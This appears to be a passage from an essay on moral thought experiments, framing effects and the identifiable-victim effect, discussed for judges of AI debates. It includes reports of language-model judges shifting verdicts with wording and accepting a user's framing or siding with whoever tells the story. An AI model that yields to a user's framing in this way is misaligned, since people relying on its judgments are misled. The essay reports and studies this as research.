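In the essay, as Brun notes, Singer used the pond only to illustrate a principle he defended separately. The principle is that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He later used the pond more to persuade. Singer distrusts moral intuitions, including those about the pond, so he can't consistently rely much on premise 2. His case for giving depends on his defence of the principle.

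Most other people readily accept premise 2, so critics usually attack premise 3. They point out that the child is close by and the famine is far away, and that thousands of other people could give to famine relief. Singer argued that neither difference matters morally. If other people were standing around the pond doing nothing, you would still have to go in. Distance seems equally unimportant if we imagine that you are in another town and can save the child by pressing a button, giving up as much as you would by going in.

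Critics also say that a rescuer can see that the child is safe, while a donor may never learn whether the money helped. This is largely a question about particular charities, and evidence may answer it.

It is harder to answer the objection that the pond is a single emergency, whereas famine relief always needs more money. If a child were drowning in the pond every morning and several more every afternoon, most people would still say that you must rescue some of them, but it is much less clear that you must give up every plan you ever make. The verdict that you must save the single child fits Singer's principle, but it also fits weaker ones, such as a duty to do your fair share or to help in emergencies you happen to come across. Someone can therefore accept that verdict and still reject his principle, although they then have to explain why the repeated rescues eventually become optional.

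### The violinist

In "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson asks you to imagine waking up to find that strangers have connected your body to a violinist's. The violinist has an illness and will die unless she stays connected to you for nine months. Nobody asked for your consent. As an analogy, the argument is this:

1. You are connected to the violinist, and disconnecting yourself will kill her.
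2. You may disconnect yourself.
3. Ending a pregnancy is similar in every respect that matters, even if a foetus has the same right to life as the violinist.
4. So a woman may end a pregnancy.

Again, critics mostly attack premise 3. You played no part in becoming connected to the violinist, but most pregnancies follow from sex that both partners chose to have. The violinist is a stranger, while the foetus is the woman's offspring. Disconnecting the violinist withdraws support, whereas some methods of abortion kill the foetus directly. The objection about consent doesn't apply to pregnancies caused by rape, but the other two don't depend on how the pregnancy began.

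Philosophers also read the case as a counterexample. Some opponents of abortion argue that a foetus has a right to life, and that one person's right to life always outweighs another person's right to decide what happens to their own body. The violinist also has a right to life, so if you may disconnect yourself, the second claim is false. On this reading, premise 3 need only be that the second claim covers the violinist, which it plainly does. It doesn't matter that the violinist is a stranger or that pregnancy usually follows from a choice.

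The counterexample is harder to resist than the analogy, but it proves less. An opponent can reply that the right to life outweighs the right to control one's body except when someone has imposed the burden by force. This narrower claim is consistent with the verdict on the violinist and may still rule out most abortions. Brun also mentions a reading on which Thomson is attacking the unstated assumption that a right to life includes a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. If the case refutes that assumption, it proves more, because the narrower claim may depend on it.

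A critic can also reject premise 2 and insist that you must stay connected. Brun allows for this response. He uses reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their moral principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together, with neither automatically taking priority. A counterexample shows that a principle and a judgment conflict, but people still have to decide which one to give up, given everything else they believe. Someone who is very sure of the principle and only mildly inclined to disconnect the violinist may reasonably keep the principle.

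### Objections to invented cases

Some thought experiments describe situations nobody has faced, such as waking up connected to a violinist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers worry about whether people can trust their intuitions in bizarre situations. Dennett shares this worry, and his rule of thumb is that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. He mocks the question of whether an animal born to a cow, but identical to a shark atom for atom, would be a shark. Brun describes two versions of this objection in ethics. R. M. Hare held that everyday moral principles only have to give the right results in the world as it is. Other critics, such as Philip Kitcher, doubt that moral intuition is reliable in situations for which neither evolution nor social practice has prepared it.

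Brun replies that a principle meant to hold in every possible situation must also hold in strange ones. Sometimes only an unrealistic case can separate two features that always occur together. To find out whether cruel treatment of animals is wrong only because they can feel it, we may have to imagine animals that feel nothing. Realistic cases can also contain distractions that make judgment less reliable. In Brun's view, strangeness is a problem when it removes something people need to know to answer. The violinist case mostly avoids this problem. The medicine is fanciful, but everyone has some idea of how much of a burden nine months attached to a stranger would be. Cases in which people split in two like amoebas are more prone to it, because when we think about promises and punishment, we take for granted that people don't split.

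Jonathan Dancy objects to any argument that moves from an imagined case to a real one, because a real situation has endless details that the imagined case lacks, and any of them might destroy the likeness. Brun answers that Dancy is asking for proof, but an analogy can support a conclusion without proving it. The support lasts until someone identifies a difference that matters. In AI debate, the opposing debater has a strong incentive to look for such a difference, but the judge should remember that the opponent may have missed it.

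Some critics object to what a scenario leaves out. The runaway trolley cases usually don't mention who is responsible for the accident or whether the workers had permission to be on the track. They also allow only two choices, so no one can try to save all six people. Leaving these things out suggests that they don't matter. However, every description leaves something out, and a scenario that included everything couldn't isolate one feature. Brun also warns that critics can avoid a hard question by adding whatever details favour their own view. When someone thinks a missing detail is important, the sensible response is to consider the case with and without it, because the omission is harmless if the verdict stays the same.

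The ticking-bomb case assumes a certainty that nobody has in real life. A terrorist has hidden a bomb that will kill thousands of people, and torturing her is the only way to learn how to defuse it in time. Henry Shue used the case in "Torture" (1978) to show that torture might be permissible in some exceptional circumstances. David Luban argued in "Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb" (2005) that real interrogators don't know that only torture will get them the right information in time. For example, they may doubt whether the bomb exists, whether they have the right prisoner, whether she knows how to defuse it and whether she will tell the truth. If they are 80% sure of each, and the four are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. Luban added that torture in real life is an institution that tends to spread, so the choice is never only about one prisoner.

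A defender can reply that it is legitimate to stipulate certainty when the target is the claim that torture would be wrong under any conditions. The case may well refute that claim. But it gives little support to a government that wants to permit torture, because the premise that real cases are like the imagined one would be false.

The health authority's choice contains a milder stipulation of the same kind. The drug *will* save the child, while the authority *expects* the vaccination programme to prevent five deaths. If the judge prefers the drug partly because a certain rescue seems better than a forecast, B should ask whether the drug is certain to work. If it works for only six patients in ten, some of the judge's preference came from how the case was described.

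### Whether cases change people's minds

In "A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision" (2015), Horne, Powell and Hummel tested whether one case can weaken belief in a general moral principle. They used a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever saves the most lives in matters of life and death. People tended to endorse it strongly. Participants then considered a dilemma in which the great majority of people judge it wrong to follow the principle, as in the surgeon case. In two experiments, considering the dilemma weakened participants' belief in the principle, and the change lasted for several hours.

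These participants responded to the conflict roughly as a good reasoner would, which is encouraging because people tend to hold moral beliefs firmly. But they could also have resolved it by changing their verdict on the dilemma, and the experiments can't show which response would have been correct. A misleading counterexample might weaken belief in a true principle just as effectively. A change in belief that lasts several hours would outlast an AI debate, so the opponent needs a chance to challenge the counterexample before the judge decides.

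"Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior" (Lindauer et al., 2020) compared how a philosophical argument and an emotional appeal affect donations to charity. The researchers, who included Singer and Greene, registered their predictions before collecting data. The argument was based on the drowning child and included the claims that people favour nearby victims because of how human psychology evolved and that this is no reason to neglect distant ones. The emotional appeal was an image of a single child in need, which earlier research had tested. Both appeals increased donations, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that combining the two would work better than either alone, but they found no significant evidence of that.

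This result makes it harder to claim that only emotion moves people to give. It doesn't show that the two appeals were equally effective, because an experiment can easily miss a modest difference. The experiment also didn't cleanly separate reason from emotion. The philosophical argument asked readers to think about a drowning child, so some of its effect may have come from the same sympathy that the image aroused. Researchers could test this by comparing the argument with a version that states Singer's principle without the pond. Donation sizes measure how persuasive an argument is, so they can't be used to judge whether it is sound.

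### Illuminating and misleading cases

Suppose A now compares the sick child to the child in the pond. "You would wade in," A tells the judge, "without asking what else you could do with your afternoon." The judge agrees, and A concludes that the authority should buy the drug. The judge is right about the pond, but only because the rescuer gives up no more than a pair of shoes and some plans. The authority would give up five lives, so the comparison is misleading.

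B can repair the case by adding five more children who are drowning further along the bank, hidden behind reeds. The rescuer has time to reach either the one child or the five. Some judges will say that the rescuer should go to the five, and others that the rescuer may save the child in plain view. Either answer helps clarify the dispute, because the case now includes the five deaths and raises the question that divides A and B, which is whether a particular person in view has a stronger claim than people who are out of sight.

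A helpful case leads people to a verdict because of a feature it shares with the disputed question, and the speaker should be able to name that feature. The verdict should stay the same when details that both sides consider irrelevant change, such as the colour of the child's coat, but it should be sensitive to changes in the relevant feature. If A says that the child's claim depends on a promise the authority made to the family, then removing the promise should weaken the judge's reluctance to turn the child away. If removing it makes no difference, the reluctance comes from something else that A has not yet identified.

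Long stories are harder to check because each added detail is another possible influence on the verdict. Sandis complained that some of Dennett's examples were so drawn out that "one cannot see the pump for the knobs". B could test A's story by asking the judge to consider the choice again with the details swapped, so that the five have names, parents and school places and the child is an anonymous patient. If the judge now favours the programme, the original verdict depended at least partly on who was described in detail.

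## Framing effects and the reliability of moral intuitions

When B swaps the details of A's story and the judge's verdict changes, A can reply that the details mattered. A has a weaker defence if the facts stay the same and the verdict changes because of the wording or order of the description, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. Some philosophers think framing effects are common enough that nobody should trust a moral intuition without further support. If they are right, the judge can't rely only on a reluctance to turn the sick child away, or on a verdict about children drowning in a pond.

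### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine an unusual disease that will probably kill 600 people, and offered one group these two programmes:

- 200 people will be saved.
- There is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

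In this group, 72% chose the certain option and 28% chose the gamble. A second group read about the same disease, but with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the second group, 78% chose the gamble.

The two versions describe the same outcomes, since 400 people die if 200 of the 600 live. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so a reasonable person could choose either option. But it is hard to defend preferring the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other.

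The trolley cases show a similar effect. In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported that people were more willing to divert the trolley when the choice was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. Philosophers usually count the order of cases as a frame too, because which case someone reads first can't affect what is right in the second.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

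Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used results like these against moral intuitions in "Framing Moral Intuitions" (2008). Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in steps that amount to this:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and they ought to know it, then the intuitions need independent confirmation.
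2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable, because wording and order make no difference to what is right.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions formed in those circumstances need independent confirmation.

Independent confirmation of a moral verdict is a reason to accept it besides the fact that it seems true. A debate can supply such reasons, but if they depend on a verdict about another case, that verdict may need confirmation too.

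The argument works even though nobody can look up the correct answers to moral questions. Suppose a woman would judge it wrong to divert the trolley if the case were described as killing one person, but permissible if the same case were described as saving five. At least one of those judgments must be false, even if we can't tell which.

Sinnott-Armstrong applied his conclusion to moral intuitions in general, because people can't usually tell whether a particular verdict of theirs depends on how someone described the case. Similarly, a shopkeeper who learns that many of her scales are faulty, but can't tell which by looking, should check each one before relying on it. Hermann (2017), a critic, describes the argument as moving from a high overall error rate to a need to confirm every moral belief.

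That inference is questionable, because people may know more about a particular intuition than that it belongs to an unreliable group. Russ Shafer-Landau replied that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child deliberately. He is probably right, but his reply does little to help the judge of an AI debate, who will rarely face a question with such an obvious answer.

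### Whether expertise helps

Having expert judges instead of ordinary people may not make moral debates less vulnerable to framing effects. Philosophers spend years comparing cases and looking for irrelevant differences between them. Yet Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which well-known types of case were presented affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's.

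The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel reports in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that 62% of philosophers who had read the switch case before the footbridge case endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the footbridge case first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to push in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% versus 28%. Even among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics, it was 62% versus 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets these results to mean that philosophers often reach a verdict for the same reasons as anyone else and then choose a principle that justifies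 it.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

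The wording had a large effect. In a disaster scenario modelled on the disease problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, compared with 32% when they described lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they had held stable opinions about them before the study, were no less affected by the wording than the rest.

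The 2015 study didn't reproduce the effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect, which 59% of philosophers endorsed after one order and 62% after the other. The groups of specialists were also small, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit of expertise. But the effects on verdicts about cases seem robust. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed them.

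Hiring philosophers as judges would therefore probably not solve the problem. However, participants in these experiments were only told to consider for themselves whether the same facts could be described in another way. An opponent in a debate can give the other description, and these studies don't show how much that would help.

### How often a frame decides the verdict

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires framing effects to be strong as well as common. If changing the wording altered only one verdict in a hundred, moral intuitions would be subject to framing effects and still be quite reliable. Demaree-Cotton therefore proposes replacing step 2 with the claim that intuitions are unreliable if a frame is likely enough to *determine* them, and she estimates how likely this is.

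One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect he knows it may have. Some participants first read a version in which the two are strangers and later one in which they are friends, while others read the versions in reverse order. Of those who read about the strangers first, 88% rated the lie worse between friends, compared with 66% of those who read about the friends first. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she estimates that order determined the verdicts of about 22% of participants and that the other 78% would have given the same verdict either way.

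Demaree-Cotton applied this method to all the suitable studies she knew of. Across the thirty statistically significant effects, the share of people who would have kept their verdict ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged about 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 45%. A 20% chance is much lower, and Demaree-Cotton thinks it probably leaves an intuition with some initial justification, which further evidence could defeat. She adds that most of the studies used strange and difficult dilemmas. Other research has found weaker framing effects when people have strong opinions, so everyday moral judgments may be more stable.

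This is a good reply to the claim that framing makes moral intuitions worthless, but the 80% figure is uncertain. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that earlier studies compared groups who saw different frames, which can hide changes that cancel out. If a new wording moves 30% of people toward a verdict and 10% away from it, the groups differ by only 20 points, although 40% of people changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong instead gave the same people both frames, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against some moral judgments.

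The average also depends on which studies go into it. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it asks which programme people favour, not what is morally right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count it as a moral judgment, since other people's lives are at stake. The wording made a difference of 47 points among the philosophers they tested, just above Sinnott-Armstrong's limit. The health authority's choice between the drug and the vaccination programme looks more like the disease problem than like Nick's lie.

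Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) that frames can also change how strongly people hold a verdict without reversing it. This matters when a judge has to weigh one intuition against another. A verdict that stays the same however the case is worded may still be false, so the 80% figure estimates only how many verdicts are stable.

### When a debater chooses the frame

An average rate of 20% applies to someone who makes a moral judgment without knowing which frame is influencing it. Demaree-Cotton notes that the chance that the frame determined the verdict is higher for people who gave the verdict it favours. Suppose a share *f* of people give some verdict when the wording favours it, and a smaller share *g* give it when the wording doesn't. If the favourable wording turns nobody away from the verdict, then a share (*f* − *g*)/*f* of those who gave the verdict under that wording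 did so because of it.

For the philosophers who read about deaths, *f* is 79% and *g* is 32%, so about 59% of those who chose the gamble would have chosen the certain option if they had read about lives saved. The 21% who chose the certain option would presumably have chosen it under either wording. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they have been given or which verdict it favours.

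In an AI debate, each debater writes its own speeches and wants a particular verdict, so its wording will usually favour that verdict. If debater A describes the choice and the judge then sides with A, the chance that the wording determined the verdict is higher than the average framing effect suggests. If the judge sides with B despite A's wording, that verdict deserves more trust. The judge can't work out from the average how much to adjust in either case, because A can choose a wording with a larger effect than the typical one.

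One speech may also contain several frames. If five frames each independently had a 20% chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 67%. Demaree-Cotton considered this worry but knew of no research on how frames combine. In a debate, some frames would favor opposite verdicts, because B chooses frames too.

Two debaters' opposing descriptions may not cancel out. Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed each participant two disasters, one described in terms of deaths and the other in terms of lives saved. Answers about the second disaster moved towards those usually given under the first wording, apparently because the first description still influenced people. If this happens in debates, a judge who hears debater A's description first may partly keep to it after hearing B's.

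### Wording that misleads and descriptions that teach

In step 2 of his argument, Sinnott-Armstrong says that wording makes no difference to what is right. This is true, but wording can affect what people learn about a case. David Mandel argues that readers of the disease problem may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so it is sensible to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because experts would probably know that the numbers were meant to be exact, and because the same words should have had the same effect in the second disaster.

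It can be hard to tell whether a change of wording also changes the case. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, asked about a man who can save several captives by shooting one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 53% said the man was obligated to shoot when he was called "Jim", but only 19% did when he was called "you". Demaree-Cotton suggests that this switch changes more than the framing, because readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. But philosophers shifted in the opposite direction, from 9% for "Jim" to 36% for "you". If "you" gives readers relevant information, the two groups must have used it very differently.

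Suppose 20 people will die without the vaccination programme and 15 will die with it. B says that the programme saves five people. A says that 15 people will still die even if the authority pays for it. Both statements are accurate, but A's makes the programme sound like a failure. A judge who turns against the programme on hearing A's version has been misled, because anyone who knows that 20 people would die without it can work out either statement from the other.

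Suppose a café asks each job applicant to work a trial week without pay. Twelve people have done so, one after another, and the owner has hired none of them. She describes the trials as a chance to show what they can do, and each week seems fair enough. Then someone says that the café has filled a job for three months without paying anyone. This description adds no new facts, but it reveals a pattern that people who considered each applicant separately could easily miss. It suggests that the owner may be exploiting people who need work.

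The second description of the café, by contrast, identifies something that matters morally however it is worded. The speaker can state it plainly, and the owner can dispute it, perhaps by showing that none of the applicants could make coffee. Once the judge has both descriptions, the speaker still has a reason to object to the trials, whereas A has no further reason to give once the judge has both descriptions in the vaccination example.

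Some cases are less clear. A debater who says that diverting the trolley kills one person, without mentioning that it saves five, may be biasing the judge or drawing attention to something important. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, so "kill" isn't just a more unpleasant word for the same thing. A fairer description would mention both the killing and the five people saved. If the judge still objects, the objection no longer depends on leaving out the five.

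### Framing effects in AI judges

Researchers often use AI models as judges, as Carro and colleagues did, so it matters whether the models' moral judgments are more stable than people's. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked a range of models to make or advise on decisions in realistic dilemmas. Their first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer doing nothing to acting, than the participants did.

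In a second study, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people didn't share. These models' decisions therefore depended on how the researchers phrased the question. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether a doctor should switch off a patient's ventilator, and "no" again when asked whether the doctor should leave it on, which would be opposite advice about the same patient.

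A single question can't always separate omission bias from a bias towards answering "no". If a model says that the doctor should not switch off the ventilator, either bias could explain the answer, so researchers have to ask the question both ways. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tries to measure omission bias in a way that doesn't depend on framing.

Models have since become much stronger, but research still finds that wording affects their moral judgments. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers kept a moral conflict the same but varied how they told the story and asked for a verdict. The four models' judgments were fairly stable under superficial changes but much more sensitive to the story's point of view. How the researchers asked for a verdict could also affect whether a model blamed the narrator.

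A model that changes its answer when a question is reworded isn't always making a mistake, and the same is true of people. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that in earlier studies of wording, two versions of a question might reasonably have meant different things. Its own audit uses pairs of questions that differ only in negation, with the correct relation between the answers fixed in advance. If a model calls an act permissible and then agrees that the act is not permissible, it has contradicted itself, whichever answer is right.

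Training can make a model more consistent without making it harder to mislead. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a language model on moral argument using rewards it gave itself. Before training, reversing the order of the options in difficult moral scenarios changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs. After training, it did so in 6.6%. But on a separate test, the share of cases in which the model accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. When the researchers instead gave the original model examples to follow, reversing the options changed only 2.1% of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. The model also still tended to side with whoever was telling the story, even when the researchers retold the same conflict from the other side.

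None of these experiments tested a model judging a debate. A bias towards "no" might matter little if the judge only has to choose between A and B. Sensitivity to point of view could matter more, because A can tell the story from the parents' side. Researchers could rerun each debate with the speeches in the opposite order and discard verdicts that change, but this would catch only some errors. An AI judge might choose the drug both times because it accepted A's description of the vaccination programme as abandoning a child.

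## Identifiable victims: bias or moral reason

Debater A can name the child, and B can't name anyone the vaccination programme would save. Psychologists long believed that this gives a speaker in A's position a large advantage because of the *identifiable-victim effect*, the reported tendency to help a specific person more than unidentified or statistical people. Large experiments have since mostly failed to find the effect. But even if it were well established, that would not show that the judge is wrong to favour the child, because an identified person might have a stronger claim to help, though philosophers disagree about this.

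### Three effects with one name

In a signed peer review of another team's research plan, the psychologist Gilad Feldman urged researchers to separate findings that often go by the same name. There are at least three:

- *Identifiability.* People give more to someone when they know who it is, for instance from a name or photograph.
- *Singularity.* People give more to one identified person than to several identified people with the same need.
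- *Insensitivity to numbers.* People's willingness to help rises little, or even falls, as more people need it.

A judge who prefers a named child to an unnamed child with the same illness is responding to identifiability. A judge who does more for one named child than for eight named children shows singularity, and one who favours a programme that saves five people as strongly as a programme that saves fifty is insensitive to numbers. The health authority's choice involves all three, as well as the difference between rescue and prevention, so a preference for the drug could come from any of the four.

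Some of the reported effect may come from how people think about proportions. Ten deaths seem worse in a village of 200 than in a country of millions. A child stuck in a well is a group of one, so a rescuer saves the whole group. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that this was the full explanation. In one experiment, a charity was raising money to build a house for a needy family. The researchers told some people that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would choose one later, but they told no one which family it was. People gave more when told that the charity had already chosen.

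This test isolates identifiability unusually well because it adds no name, face or story. The preference is also hard to defend, since a family needs a house just as much whether the charity picks that family this week or next.

### The lesson that lowered giving

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for completing an unrelated survey. They then handed out a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and said that the money would go to her. Others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. These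 were the average donations:

| | To Rokia | To statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson almost closed the gap between donations to Rokia and donations to statistical victims, but only because people who received it gave Rokia less than half as much as people who didn't. Donations to statistical victims barely changed. The researchers called this effect perverse because the lesson made people more consistent but reduced the money given to the hungry.

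Three further experiments gave similar results. The lesson had the same effect whether it said that people react more strongly to individuals or less strongly to statistics. Donations averaged $2.38 when a letter described only Rokia and $1.43 when it also included the statistics. People gave less to Rokia after doing arithmetic than after answering questions about feelings, but the choice of task didn't affect donations to statistical victims.

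Small and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows the correct amount to give a hungry stranger, so their experiment can't show whether people gave Rokia too much or the others too little. They wrote, "The bias is simply that people care inconsistently." But calling this inconsistent assumes that Rokia and the statistical victims have equal claims to help. If an identified person has a stronger claim, giving her more could be consistent.

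Besides identification, the letters differed in scale, since one described a single girl and the other millions of people, and only Rokia's letter had a photograph. A donor might reasonably think that $3 can do more to help one girl than to relieve a famine. Each group had only about 30 people, and those who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics.

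Small and colleagues suggest that sympathy for identified victims may still do good overall, because without it people might give less to anyone. This defence doesn't apply to the health authority, which has a fixed budget. If B warns the judge about the effect and the judge then cares less about the child, the money goes to the vaccination programme instead of going unspent. The warning still wouldn't settle whether the judge had been right to care more about the child.

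### What later experiments found

In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of *r* = .05 between identifying victims and helping them. That correlation accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. One of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of .004. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same experiments, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated the correlation at .002. Feldman cites both averages in his review and discloses that some readers might see his failed replications as a conflict of interest.

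Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication and lists no others. Participants in the repeat experiment said what they would donate, whereas the original participants gave away real money, so the two experiments are not fully comparable.

Another failed replication can't be explained that way. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported an experiment much like the health authority's choice. Participants read about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on an expensive new drug, and said how much they would contribute. Some also saw the children's names, ages and photographs. Identification increased contributions for the single child but not for the group. Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans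 and found no effect of identifying the victims, of having only one victim, or of the two combined. Donations were hypothetical in both versions, but the later one capped them at $5, and many people offered the full amount, which may have hidden some differences.

The result is only partly reassuring about the judge. Participants favoured neither the one child nor the eight, although the same sum would have saved seven more lives. Insensitivity to numbers could therefore hurt B even if naming the child gives A no advantage. The researchers also found that Americans offered less when they learned that the children were Russian, so identifying a victim can reduce help if the audience feels distant from that person.

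In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) report five studies with 7,996 participants. More detail about a victim affected people's emotions but did not make them say they would donate more. In one study, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer produced stronger emotions than a description of a hospital's work, yet it reduced the amounts people offered. A judge who feels more for the child may therefore be no more likely to choose the drug.

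The same researchers found a way to make people more sensitive to numbers. They asked for donations towards Christmas presents for 20 poor children. The average offer for all 20 rose from about $47 to $90 when people were first asked how much they would give to one child. Thinking about an individual doesn't have to distract people from a group, and B could describe one imagined patient to help the judge appreciate what five deaths mean.

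Some evidence still favours the effect. *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021) found that people gave more to identified victims when researchers had put the donors in a bad mood, but not when the donors were in a good one. If that is right, A might gain something just by making the debate gloomy. *What works to increase charitable donations?* (2022), a review of 21 earlier reviews, listed emphasis on individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to raise money, but such a review inherits any bias in the underlying studies. René Bekkers and colleagues focused on replications in a 2026 preprint. According to *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026), they concluded that the effect had not held up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

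Identifying a victim probably has little effect on donations on average, though it may matter sometimes. None of the donation experiments asked people to judge a moral debate. Unlike a donor, a judge who must choose between a named child and five strangers can't give a little to each, and hears a much longer story.

### AI models and the same appeal

The effect may be larger in some AI judges. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of these experiments on 16 AI models. With a hypothetical $5 to allocate, the models gave an average of $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to statistical victims, but they differed widely. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B strongly favoured the identified victim, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave more to the statistical victims. A developer would therefore need to test the particular model that will judge.

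Asking the models to reason step by step widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations, while asking them to reason about lives saved per dollar removed it. The second instruction would be a poor remedy in the debate between A and B, because it would have the judge count lives when A and B disagree about whether that is enough.

Raiyan also gave the models a lesson about the effect. Donations to identified victims stayed the same and donations to statistical victims fell by about 18 cents, which widened the gap. Raiyan likens this to the result with human donors, but those donors gave less to Rokia after the lesson. The lesson reduced total giving in both cases, but it made only the human donors more consistent.

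These results come from a preprint by a single researcher, and the sums of money were imaginary. The models could nearly always describe the effect when asked, so their training data presumably covered it. Their answers may partly reflect what they had learned about the Rokia experiment.

### Whether an identified person has a stronger claim

In "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money for an operation to prolong a six-year-old girl's life, but few will be moved by news that lower taxes will let hospitals decline and cause slightly more deaths. *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, examines whether this preference for identified victims has any moral basis.

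A name or face does not seem to strengthen anyone's claim by itself. People who defend the preference for identifiable victims usually appeal to something that tends to accompany identification, such as concentrated risk. Suppose the vaccination programme would lower the chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 for each of 500,000 people, preventing five deaths on average. The sick child, however, is almost certain to die without the drug. If people who face the worst prospects have the strongest claims, the child's claim is much stronger than that of any one person waiting for a vaccination.

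This argument doesn't depend on knowing who the child is. Rescuers who hear knocking from a collapsed mine have the same reason to dig, even if they don't know who is trapped. If B read out the names of all 500,000 people on the vaccination register, everyone would be identified but nobody's risk would change.

A related argument concerns what the authority can justify to each person. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject. We test this by comparing individuals' objections, without adding up many small ones to outweigh a large one. The child can object that the vaccination programme means near-certain death, while someone on the register can object only that the drug means forgoing a 1 in 100,000 improvement in their chance of survival. On this comparison, the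 authority should buy the drug.

The usual reply is that statistical victims are just as real. If the authority buys the drug, about five more people will die, and each will lose as much as the child would have lost. Their risk looks small now because nobody knows who they are. Some may already have an undetected weakness that makes the infection very dangerous, in which case their low risk reflects only our ignorance. If we compare objections after the deaths, five people have objections as serious as the child's, and it is hard to see why the child's should outweigh theirs.

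Followers of Scanlon disagree about whether to compare people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Johann Frick defends the earlier comparison in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). He points out that a vaccine may be in everyone's interest even if it is almost certain to kill one of the millions who receive it. If we looked only at that person's death, we might have to forbid the vaccine. But Frick accepts that the earlier comparison can favour saving one trapped miner over safety measures that would save more miners later. He concludes that what we can justify to each individual is only part of morality, and that the number of deaths matters too.

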